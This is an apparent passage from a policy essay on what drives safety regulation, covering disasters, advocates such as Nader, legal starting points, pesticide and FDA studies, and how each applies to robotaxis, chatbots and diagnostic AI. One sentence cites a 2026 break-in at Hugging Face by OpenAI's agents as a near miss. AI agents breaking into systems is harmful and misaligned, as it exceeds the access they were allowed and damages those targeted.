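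Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue against Sunstein that risk regulation also endorses some cultural values over others. If so, some of the gap between public fear and expert estimates comes from disagreement about what matters. Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this, and would let people's considered values guide policy if those people have the facts right.

### Disasters without laws, and harms without disasters

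Many disasters, such as those on the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor*, change nothing. Defenders of the alarm view can reply that one of the five steps was missing. In 1824 Congress had almost no information about boilers and little time left in the session. By 1838 it had seven years of experiments and a bill that had passed the Senate. The drug bill was five years old when Roosevelt signed it, and the EPA was already drafting a waste law before Love Canal became news.

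This reply is reasonable but too easy to make, because anyone who starts from a law and looks backwards will usually find a disaster and an old draft bill. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow tragedies. A fair test would list every disaster of a given kind and count how many led to rules.

The failures may also be systematic. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. While it lasts, policy can stay the same despite events that might otherwise have changed it.

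Another objection is that interest groups decide which events become famous. The Alar campaign planned to repeat its message across many outlets until consumers could not avoid it, and companies that want to limit lawsuits publicise outlandish damages awards in the same way. A taxi union could do the same with a robotaxi crash. Kuran and Sunstein agree that this happens. But Gibbs had no trade to protect, and a frightening event helped an unorganised neighbourhood overcome the collective action problem Olson described. The effect of alarm alone is better studied in AI uses that displace nobody.

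Slow or hidden harms are the hardest cases for this view. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* notes that governments often ignore changes in statistics, although rising opioid deaths did eventually get policymakers' attention. The elixir deaths could have stayed hidden too, because the victims were scattered across the country and took one to three weeks to die of what looked like kidney failure. The deaths became known because doctors compared cases and a laboratory tested the medicine. So a duty to report harm, which scores only 1 on the scale, may determine whether the public ever hears of a hazard that could justify a rule scoring 3.

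### AI harms that are statistical, private or still to come

If a diagnostic program misses one more tumour per thousand scans than a radiologist, many patients suffer and none of them can tell that the software was the cause. Public interest theory predicts a rule once somebody measures the difference, while the alarm view predicts one only after the harm becomes a story that alarms the public.

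Driver assistance is in a similar position, because its crashes happen one at a time with a human to blame. A driverless car that injures someone makes national news, as the Cruise crash of 2023 did. The alarm view therefore predicts stricter rules for robotaxis than for driver assistance, as does the opposition view. If rules tighten after a crash in places where drivers have not organised, that timing could support the alarm view over the opposition view.

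Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, harm users in private conversations. Public interest theory would support rules where users are children or cannot judge how the chatbots affect them, and would count dependence and lost skills as harms, as well as deaths. If public alarm drives the rules, they would probably focus on suicide and on children, because reporters covering a death linked to a chatbot have a named victim and a family to interview, which they rarely have when covering dependence.

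The worst harms feared from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have not happened. If an accident that would kill a million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Public interest theory would treat that risk as seriously as a product that kills 1,000 people every year. The alarm view predicts little regulation until an accident happens, then a rule aimed at preventing a repeat. A strict, binding rule passed before any serious incident would be evidence against the alarm view.

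Harm abroad can also prompt legislation. The sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mainly in Europe and Australia, and Congress responded in 1962 by passing a drug bill that was already pending. A near miss, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, could have the same effect if a bill is ready.

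## The case that advocates and existing regulators decide

An AI use that threatens nobody's income could face strict safety rules even without public alarm. An advocate may win them for people who are not organised, or a regulator may already have the power to impose them under an older law.

### How an advocate manages without members

If Olson is right, firms should nearly always win in what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms face an advocate for the unorganised public. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, the political scientist R. Shep Melnick calls such models "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete", because American environmental groups grew and won strict laws that industry opposed.

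Melnick, drawing on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, argues that legislators worry about voters who are not paying attention yet. Suppose a legislator won a district of 200,000 voters by 4,000 votes. If 2,000 voters, one in a hundred, switch to the opponent over a vote on car safety, the lead is gone. An advocate only has to convince the legislator that these voters might find out about the vote, without recruiting them or raising money from them.

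Arnold's example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers. Reporters spread the labels and challengers used them in elections. After this had worked a few times, the possibility of a label was often a sufficient threat. The tactic works best when the advocate can say that somebody else will pay. Campaigners against smog could promise clean air to millions at the expense of the car industry, which had caused the problem.

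### Ralph Nader and the 1966 car safety law

Nader's first big success was over car design. Traffic accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965, and carmakers blamed drivers and roads. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) recounts that the federal government already regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law.

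Good arguments had not been enough to change this. In 1959 Nader and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, each published an article arguing that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars, but Congress passed no law. *A Moment in Time* (2021), Weingroff's history for the Federal Highway Administration, shows that Nader's advantages by 1966 were mostly access and publicity.

Nader gained access through government. Moynihan, by then at the Labor Department, hired him in 1964 as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Nader also advised, unpaid, a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, which held 11 hearings on traffic safety between March 1965 and March 1966. The subcommittee supplied staff, witnesses and press attention, which a membership organisation would otherwise have had to pay for.

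Nader also had inside information, from sources that included lawsuits, engineering journals, industry engineers and whistleblowers, according to the Bend Bulletin's *How 'Unsafe at Any Speed' shook the auto world*. The resulting book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, appeared in November 1965 and sold modestly. In January 1966 Nader persuaded a friend, the attorney general of Iowa, to hold hearings there. *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas* (Bollier 2004), an admiring account on Nader's own website, explains that this was clever because the carmakers opposed state regulation in Iowa and so could not then tell Congress that safety was a matter for the states.

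General Motors (GM) then unintentionally helped Nader's campaign. His book had attacked its Chevrolet Corvair, and a lawyer working for the company hired private detectives to look into his politics, friends and sex life. On 11 February 1966, the day after Nader first testified, two men followed him to the Capitol and asked a guard where he had gone. When the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about this, he told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a hearing shown on national television, and the book became a bestseller.

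President Johnson had sent Congress a car safety bill that month. Both houses strengthened it. The Senate passed it 76 to 0, and the House passed the final version 365 to 0. The act required the government to set safety standards, banned the sale of cars that did not meet them, and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects.

Deaths per 100 million miles rose from 5.3 in 1962 to 5.7 in 1964, which gives some support to the view that the hazard, rather than Nader, led to federal standards. But the rate was 11.4 in 1940, and no federal standards followed. There was also no single disaster like the *Moselle*, only tens of thousands of separate crashes. A scandal about a company's behaviour caught the public's attention, and it had injured nobody. Culpepper and Lee make a similar argument about scandals in general in *Billionaire Backlash*. As Prospect summarises it, scandals make it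 embarrassing for legislators to side with lobbyists, which gives policy entrepreneurs a chance to pass laws that would normally fail.

It is also hard to find a bootlegger, a group that pressed for the rules because it would profit from them. Insurers were the obvious candidates, since safer cars should mean smaller claims, but Nader accused them of keeping quiet about unsafe designs they had known about for years.

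Luck and weak opponents mattered too. NCJRS (1989), a US Justice Department reference service, summarises a history of car safety that treats the act as a failure of corporate strategy as much as a victory for consumers. The big four carmakers had little presence in Washington and little idea how to behave there. Frontier AI companies are unlikely to repeat that mistake, so an advocate could probably achieve less against them than Nader did against the carmakers.

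An advocate's success also does not show that they were right about the product. The New Republic's *Nader and the Corvair* maintains that Nader was wrong about that car. Melnick, who is sympathetic to the idea that advocates matter, accepts that they often win publicity by exaggerating risks and hiding costs.

The victory also did not last without further effort. Melnick cites Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that regulatory laws result from short bursts of public agitation, after which the agencies drift towards the industries they oversee. By the end of 1974, according to the NCJRS summary, the car safety agency had no strategy for getting air bags and similar devices into cars, and GM then joined the other carmakers to defeat the rule that would have required them. To prevent this sort of drift, Nader had set up the Center for Auto Safety with the publisher of Consumer Reports. The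 center read some 350 letters a week from car owners, petitioned for new standards and sued to force recalls.

### Four legal starting points

Even a very good advocate has to start from existing law, and American law treats new products very differently depending on their category.

| Product | What the maker must do first | Who must act to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Obtain Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certificates for the design and for each aircraft | The maker or operator who wants to fly |
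| Medical devices | Obtain the FDA's permission for most devices of moderate or high risk | The maker who wants to sell |
| Cars | Certify that the car meets federal standards, without waiting for approval | The injured, or a regulator willing to write a standard or pursue a defect |
| Online platforms | Nothing | The injured, who may need Congress to change the law before they can sue |

Aircraft and the riskier medical devices need prior approval, which scores 3 on the rule-strength scale. Self-certification, which applies to cars, falls between 2 and 3 because the standards are binding but no regulator checks the car before it goes on sale. Driving software can therefore reach the public without federal approval, so long as the car itself meets the standards. States decide who may drive and on what terms, which is one reason drivers' unions focus so much effort on the states.

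Online platforms start with slightly less regulation than a business covered only by general law, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act exempts them from part of that law. Under this 1996 statute, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post. Congress and the courts have made exceptions, but a person harmed by a post usually cannot sue the website the way a person harmed by a faulty ladder can sue its manufacturer.

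The starting point matters because people who are content with the existing law can win by doing nothing. Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads X-rays. If the law requires prior approval, the company has to persuade the regulator. If the company gives up, the software stays off the market, even if radiologists who dislike it have done nothing. If the law lets anyone sell such software, the company can start at once, and patients whose cancers the software missed have to find each other, work out that it was to blame, and campaign for a rule.

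The difference is larger if Olson is right, since the company is already organised and the patients are not. So a prior-approval system should face steady pressure to loosen, while a free-entry system should stay unchanged for a long time even if the product is dangerous. Changing a statute is hard for anyone. Melnick points out that nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but none passed until 1990.

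An incumbent's power to resist a new product therefore depends partly on whether a regulator already has to approve that kind of product. The FAA makes the maker of a new aircraft prove that it is safe, but opponents of a new website have to get a law passed.

### Why an agency might act without anyone asking

Carpenter (2010) argues in *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs, that the agency's reputation is the main source of its power. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that this reputation influences the public because people believe the agency "has kept them safe". A good reputation lets an agency resist companies and keep its authority, so its officials take care to protect it. This gives the agency a reason to use its power to refuse products, whereas capture theory predicts that it would approve whatever a strong industry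 wanted.

Thalidomide contributed a great deal to that belief. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly requesting better evidence from the manufacturer, though no union or patients' group had asked her to.

Officials who think this way do not treat all mistakes alike. DeLong repeats a point from Wilson's book: for an FDA official, a catastrophe means another thalidomide, and does not mean the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. Let *p* be the probability that a new product is dangerous, *L* the damage to the agency's reputation if it approves a dangerous product, and *l* the smaller damage if it refuses a good one. Approval is the safer choice for the agency only when

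*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *l*, which means *p* < *l* / (*L* + *l*)

If approving a dangerous product would hurt the agency nine times as much as refusing a good one, it should approve only when the probability of danger is below 10 per cent. Suppose patients then organise and make refusals embarrassing, as AIDS activists did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. If refusing a good product now hurts the agency a third as much as approving a dangerous one, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. So an agency may be strict when nobody is pressing for strictness, and outside pressure may loosen its rules.

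Fear of ridicule can have similar effects. DeLong recalls that the federal workplace-safety agency got into more trouble for a booklet warning farmers about slippery manure than for its important decisions. Wilson thought that agencies often wrote rules for unlikely events to protect themselves, even when critics saw those rules as empire-building.

Reviewers have disagreed about Carpenter's book. *Regulating by Repute*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, presents it as an answer to economists who expect regulators to be corrupt or captured, and as evidence that drug regulation went well for decades. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, admires the history but doubts that it reveals what motivates regulators. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* treats it as the story of officials entrenching and extending their own power. In both the favorable and hostile readings,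 the agency acts without outside pressure. They differ on whether its rules would match the hazard. A concern for reputation suggests they would only where the public can see the harm and knows whom to blame.

The theory also applies only where an agency has responsibility. If a chatbot harms someone and no agency had to approve it, no agency's reputation suffers much.

### Objections and replies

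A sceptic could say that a starting point of prior approval is only an old political victory. According to an interview published by Harvard FAS, about 200 food safety bills died in Congress before Upton Sinclair exposed the meat industry. The elixir deaths led to prior approval for drugs, and Congress extended it to medical devices in 1976 after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured many women. In aviation, by contrast, aircraft companies themselves wanted federal licensing in the 1920s because they thought the public would not trust flying without it.

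So existing law cannot be the whole explanation. But these campaigns were not about AI. Nobody in 1976 was trying to keep diagnostic software off the market, and if such software faces strict rules today because of the 1976 law, neither its present opponents nor its present hazard produced those rules. The categories do not reflect past death tolls very well either. By 1965 cars were killing far more people than aircraft, but the federal rules covered aircraft.

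The usual complaint about policy entrepreneurs is that somebody has to pay them. Melnick writes that American environmental groups kept going on early grants from foundations such as Ford and Carnegie, legal fees that courts awarded for successful lawsuits, and small sums from members who believed in the cause. Nader paid people very little. Thirteen lawyers at one of his groups earned $4,500 a year each, and 30,000 people applied for 200 places on the 1970 summer investigations. In 1970 GM paid $425,000 to settle Nader's lawsuit over the detectives, and he promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring the company.

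The sums are small beside a carmaker's budget, so the objection limits the theory but does not defeat it. Funders and volunteers choose which causes to support, and Melnick thinks groups that depend on conviction will favour apocalyptic messages and villains. Harms that are dull or partly self-inflicted, such as the loss of skills through heavy use of chatbots, may never find an advocate.

As with disasters, a fair test has to count the attempts that failed, such as Nader's in 1959.

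### What each explanation predicts

If advocates decide, safety rules should appear where a harm has sympathetic victims, a company that can be made to pay, and a campaigner with funding and a friendly committee. They should come soon after a scandal or a well-publicised hearing, and weaken later unless a watchdog keeps monitoring the issue. Harm to children from chatbots fits this description well. It would count against the theory if campaigns with all these advantages repeatedly failed, especially if similar campaigns succeeded once a union joined.

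If existing law decides, an AI product would face the rules of whatever category it falls into, almost regardless of how dangerous it is or who opposes it. A small drone is legally an aircraft, so it would face strict rules from the start, which would then loosen as drone companies lobbied. A new kind of website would face hardly any. The best test is a product that could fall into either a strictly or a lightly regulated category. A chatbot comes under the FDA's device rules if its maker sells it as a treatment for depression, but not if the maker sells nearly the same software as a friend.

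Pairs of uses under the same regulator cannot test this, because the statute is part of *A*, the term that cancels out in the rough model, but they can test Carpenter's theory. If the theory is right, an agency that guards its reputation should be stricter with whichever product would embarrass it more, even if nobody is lobbying, and should be slow to notice harms caused by its own refusals. If an agency had clear authority over a visible hazard and did nothing until campaigners or a court forced it to act, that would be evidence against the theory.

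## What statistical studies of other hazards found

Case histories such as the elixir deaths or Nader's campaign fit several explanations, because each involved a hazard, a scandal and an advocate. A statistical study can compare many decisions, made with and without organised pressure, and estimate how much each factor mattered. The best one for this purpose is about pesticides.

### One agency, 245 decisions

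Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied 19 pesticides that farmers used on food and that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA completed special reviews of all 19 between 1975 and 1989. It made 245 decisions, one for each pesticide on each crop, such as alachlor on soybeans, and cancelled 39 per cent of these uses.

The law told the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. The agency published its estimates of both, proposed a decision, invited comments and then issued a final decision. Cropper and colleagues could therefore use the figures that officials had and a record of who commented. One agency made every decision under one statute, so *A* in the rough model of rule strength is the same throughout.

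Both the hazard and the pressure mattered. The researchers summarised the size of the effects in the magazine *Resources* in 1991:

| Factor | Change in the chance of cancellation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Environmental groups commented | +49 |
| Growers' organisations commented | −27 |
| Academics commented | −19 |
| The pesticide could harm reproduction | about +15 |
| Each extra $1 million that growers would lose in the first year | about −1 |

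Cropper and colleagues infer from the minus sign that most of the academics were writing on behalf of growers or manufacturers.

The EPA also weighed cancer risk, but very unevenly. It acted as if preventing one cancer was worth about $35 million among workers who apply pesticides, but only $60,000 among people who eat the residues. Cropper and colleagues suggest this was because the workers were an identifiable group facing large individual risks. Officials may also have distrusted the food estimates, which were known to overstate the risk. If regulators generally think this way, they would give little weight to a small risk spread over every user of an AI product, even if nobody lobbied against a rule.

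The agency banned captan, a fungicide, on 44 fruits and vegetables where the risk was often tiny, because growers would lose almost nothing. It was therefore not simply banning whatever exceeded a fixed level of risk. Public interest theory predicts this result, but the opposition view does too, since growers who lose almost nothing have little reason to fight a ban.

### Why the effects do not add up

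Each figure in the table describes a single change from a typical starting point, so adding several together gives wrong and sometimes impossible answers. For instance, adding 49 points to a use's 60 per cent chance of cancellation would give 109 per cent.

The study used a probit model, which gives each decision a score and converts the score into a probability using the bell curve. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of cancellation, 1 means 84 per cent and 2 means 98 per cent. The same change in score therefore shifts the probability a lot when it is near 50 per cent and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 100 per cent.

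A companion paper, *Pesticide Regulation and the Rule-making Process* (1992), gives the weights for a slightly simpler version of the model. Suppose a pesticide could harm reproduction, banning it on one crop would cost growers $2 million, and its cancer risks are at the median. The score starts at −1.38. Reproductive harm adds 0.50, the growers' losses subtract 0.07 per $1 million, and the cancer risks add about 0.01, for a total of −1.01. Comments from environmental groups add 3.33, while comments from growers subtract 1.92 and comments from academics subtract 1.85.

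| Who comments | Score | Chance of cancellation | Chance if the points simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1.01 | 16% | 16% |
| Environmental groups | 2.32 | 99% | 65% |
| Environmental groups and growers | 0.40 | 65% | 38% |
| All three | −1.45 | 7% | 19% |

In this example, a ban is almost certain if only environmental groups comment, but less likely than it was at the start if all three groups do. In practice, all three commented on only 17 per cent of the EPA's proposals to cancel a use.

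The comment period also seems to have changed how the EPA weighed the evidence. The agency reversed 45 of its 116 proposed cancellations, which involved five chemicals. New data on risks and costs do not explain the reversals well. In the companion paper, the formula that best fitted the proposals correctly predicted only 63 per cent of final decisions when given the updated figures. Adding the comments raised this to 79 per cent, and allowing the EPA's weighting of risks and costs to change raised it to 93 per cent. The value the EPA placed on preventing a cancer among pesticide workers fell from $72 million to $35 million. The researchers suggest that the people who would lose from a ban had been able to make their case by the time of the final decision.

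The main weakness is that the 245 decisions cover only 19 chemicals, so they are not all independent. Captan alone accounts for 65 of the decisions and 44 of the 96 cancellations. If an environmental group objected to captan on every crop, the data would show 65 interventions.

### Groups choose their fights

A larger problem is that groups choose which pesticides to comment on. Suppose an agency ignores comments and cancels 80 of 100 pesticides that endanger wildlife and 20 of 100 that do not. If environmental groups comment on 90 of the dangerous pesticides and 10 of the others, the agency will cancel 74 of the 100 they commented on (72 dangerous and 2 others) and 26 of the 100 they did not. The comments will appear to have raised the chance of cancellation by 48 percentage points, although they had no effect.

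Cropper and colleagues found signs of this selection problem. Environmental groups commented more often when a pesticide endangered marine life, and growers commented more often when they had more to lose. The study controls for both factors, but it records danger to marine life only as yes or no. If the groups chose the worst cases among those marked yes, the estimated effect of their comments would include the effect of the extra danger.

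Selection can also hide influence. Growers were more likely to comment once the EPA had proposed a ban, so their comments cluster in cases that were already going against them, which makes growers look less influential than they were. Pesticide manufacturers commented on virtually every decision, so the study had almost no decisions without them for comparison and could not estimate their influence. AI developers may well comment as consistently on AI rules, which would make their influence similarly hard to estimate.

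Who runs the agency matters too. Anne Burford, whom many regarded as unsympathetic to environmentalists, headed the EPA in the early 1980s. No environmental group commented on the 75 decisions proposed during her tenure, possibly because the groups thought it was futile. Growers submitted half of their comments in those two years. The EPA cancelled only 7 of the 75 uses it decided in 1982, compared with 89 of the other 170.

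Burford, as administrator, both discouraged the groups' comments and issued the decisions, so the model cannot reliably separate her effect from that of the missing comments in explaining why there were fewer bans. Otherwise the groups' silence might have been a useful natural experiment, because its cause had nothing to do with the chemicals.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments to individual requirements in 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the requirements that drew five or more commenters and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent influence of comments may therefore come from people commenting on the kinds of rule that the EPA revises anyway. Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had mentioned.

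### Nine British hazards

Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin compared several kinds of danger in Britain. The government set extremely strict limits on pesticides in drinking water, but the limits it recommended for radon, a radioactive gas, could allow 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year.

*Explaining risk regulation regimes*, an early paper by Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), tested a version of public interest theory on four hazards: radon in homes, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues, and benzene in the air. This version predicts that government will do the minimum needed where people cannot easily find out about a risk, avoid it, or use the courts. Only the regulation of dangerous dogs fitted the prediction, and not completely. In the other three cases, the state did more than predicted in some respects and less in others.

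The resulting book, *The Government of Risk*, covers nine regimes. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* also lists radon and benzene at work, sex offenders released into the community, and local road safety, with pesticides in food and in water as separate regimes. In their 2001 summary of the book in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation*, the three writers say that market failure, public opinion and organised groups each provide part of the explanation.

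Their examples suggest that public opinion often shapes the standard, while organised interests shape what happens afterwards. Green lobbies and public opinion favoured the European air quality rules, but the transport lobby won a delay of several years. The strict limits on pesticides in drinking water also matched public opinion, but for years the government did not enforce them in England and Wales because of the cost. Police officers enforced the unpopular Dangerous Dogs Act only briefly before they went back to tolerating a dog's first bite.

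A study of AI that scored only statutes would miss all of this. Prior approval scores 3 on the rule-strength scale, but if nobody enforces it, companies can operate as if it scored 0. If organised opponents mostly affect enforcement, such a study would also understate their power.

Radon in homes is the British case most like an AI harm without an organised opponent. It seeps up from the ground, so campaigners have no company to blame. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined whether the regulators of six hazards had become more open with the public. Only three faced strong demands for openness. Regulation of domestic radon began closed and, without outside pressure, barely changed. The finding concerns openness rather than strictness, but it counts against the idea that regulators improve steadily by themselves.

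The British study has nine cases and many possible causes, so it cannot show how large each effect was. Its judgements also depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. The comparison is still useful because it includes hazards that the state mostly left alone.

### Patient groups and the speed of drug approval

Carpenter, who argues that agencies protect their reputations, also tested how outside groups affect the FDA's decisions. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) compares how long the agency took to review different drugs, controlling for many clinical differences. Reviews were shorter for diseases whose richest patient organisation had more money, and for diseases that got more media coverage. The number of patient groups was also related to review time, but not linearly. Which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference.

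This supports both the opposition view and the alarm view, since money and news coverage each had an effect. But the pressure came from people who wanted the product, and it made the regulator faster. A study of AI should therefore measure pressure from people who want a product as well as from organised opponents. For example, patients who want an AI diagnostic tool might offset the influence of doctors who don't want it.

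The selection problem also applies here. A disease may have rich charities and regular news coverage because it kills many people, so a quick drug review could be a response to the deaths rather than to the charities or the coverage. Clinical controls reduce this concern but cannot remove it. A drug company may also prefer to develop drugs for diseases whose patients are already organised.

The agency's resources also matter. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. A regulator with few people who understand AI may act slowly regardless of the hazard or who is lobbying.

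### How unevenly rules save lives

Another way to test whether rules follow hazards is to compare what different measures cost per year of life saved. If hazard alone determined the rules, this cost should be roughly similar across measures, because regulators would keep tightening the cheap rules until they were as expensive as the rest. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control.

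Rules that followed measured hazard would be unlikely to produce such a spread, but the spread does not show that organised groups caused it. Published analyses include measures that governments considered and never adopted. People may also reasonably pay more to avoid risks that others impose on them, as Cropper and colleagues point out about similar figures. Fear of chemicals would produce the same pattern. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the hazard explanation than for any of the others.

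### What a test for AI would need

A study of AI could treat each use in each state or country in each year, such as robotaxis in Texas in 2025, as one observation. It should include places and years with no rule and no bill.

The researcher has to measure the hazard before the rule takes effect. A state that bans robotaxis will have no robotaxi crashes, so measuring the hazard afterwards would make strict rules look like a response to safe products. The crash rate per mile in places that allow robotaxis is a better measure. Similarly, union membership before the technology arrived is a better measure of union strength than lobbying on a particular bill, since unions lobby where they expect it to matter. The study would also need data on earlier news coverage, the developers' political strength, the law that already applied, and how far officials enforced the rule.

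States that have strong unions may regulate everything more strictly. To cancel this out, a researcher could make a paired comparison within each state *s*:

*R*(robotaxis, *s*) − *R*(driver assistance, *s*) = *k* + *b* × *O*(*s*)

Here *O*(*s*) is the drivers' organised strength in state *s*, and *k* is the effect of differences between the two products that are the same in every state, including differences in their hazards. If *b* is clearly above zero, robotaxis face relatively stricter rules where drivers are better organised. The rule-strength scores only rank the rules, so it would be safer to ask whether the robotaxi rule is the stricter of the two than to subtract one score from the other.

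It would be harder to estimate the effect of the hazard, because the danger of a product varies mostly between products and much less between states. Six uses of AI in 50 states make 300 observations. But a standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent observations they are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 observations are worth about 12. The same calculation for the pesticide study, with about 13 decisions per chemical, turns 245 decisions into about 35. So state laws could give a reasonable estimate of what organised opposition does, but for the effect of hazard, adding more uses of AI would help far more than adding more states.

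### What the 2026 data can show

Several large datasets published in 2026 cover parts of this question. The largest, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), contains 42.3 million comments on American federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and links many of them to changes in the rules. Of the unions' comments, 39 per cent were mainly about safety and 30 per cent mainly about economics, while 63 per cent of industry's were mainly about economics. A group's arguments are therefore a poor guide to whether its members' income is at stake, and researchers need to measure that separately.

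The dataset is weakest for the agencies a study of AI would need most. The model used for one step in linking comments to rules scored below 0.1 out of 1 at finding the right matches for NHTSA, which regulates car safety, and for the FDA, which regulates medical devices. There were few test examples for either agency, however. More than 30 million of the comments also went to the Federal Communications Commission alone.

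*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. That counts against the idea that companies win by flooding regulators with technical material. But the study measures what regulators received, not how they used it, and the government responses it covers include guidance and reports, which would score 0 as safety rules. It also leaves out 10,452 short comments, most of them from individuals, so it offers little evidence about public alarm.

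Parliamentary debates show what politicians say before any law exists. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 per cent were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 22 per cent were about regulating or restricting it. Governing parties leaned further towards adoption than opposition parties did. So even when the subject is jobs, the parties best placed to pass laws mostly do not ask for restrictions. The speeches could be used to measure political attention by country and year, but they cover the workplace rather than safety in general, and the study does not link them to laws.

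*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) has the dataset closest to what is needed. It covers 1,260 AI policies, but only 99 are bills with a known outcome, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. A rule based only on whether a bill was in the US Congress predicted the outcome with 86 per cent accuracy, averaged over the bills that passed and those that failed. A language model that read the text of the bills reached 80 per cent. Where a bill starts therefore matters a great deal, which fits the view that existing institutions decide much of the result.

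Le and colleagues set out to predict whether bills pass, so they did not score them by hazard, strictness or organised opposition. They recorded no earlier events for 64 per cent of the bills, which rules out a proper test of whether disasters lead to laws. Other researchers could add the missing scores, but a common rule of thumb allows about one explanatory factor for every ten cases of the rarer outcome. The 38 bills that passed would therefore allow three or four factors, too few to cover hazard, opposition, public alarm, the developers' strength and the existing law.

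## Self-driving vehicles: does opposition change the rules when the hazard does not?

A robotaxi that carries passengers in Phoenix may not carry them in Boston. The car and its software would be the same, but the drivers in Boston have a union. Comparing places therefore shows fairly directly how organised opposition affects the rules. Another test is to compare robotaxis, which take work from drivers, with driver assistance, which takes work from nobody but also puts software in control of cars on the same roads. Both comparisons need a measure of how dangerous the vehicles are.

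### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, logs more driverless miles than any other American company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, excluding freeways and counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
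|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95 per cent confidence, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below 58. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the same method gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent.

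The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar result using a different method. Robotaxi companies have had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would not report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and 0.19 times (0.11 to 0.32) for crashes that caused a non-fatal injury.

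Insurance claims are a third check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Because Waymo's cars are new, the study also compared them with people driving the latest models, and found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent.

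These results have limits that matter politically. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A drivers' union could fairly ask how Waymo compares with sober professionals, but no public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. In the IIHS sample, about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the data offer little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Boston or Minneapolis winter. The findings apply only to Waymo because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, such studies need mileage data that few operators publish.

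### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

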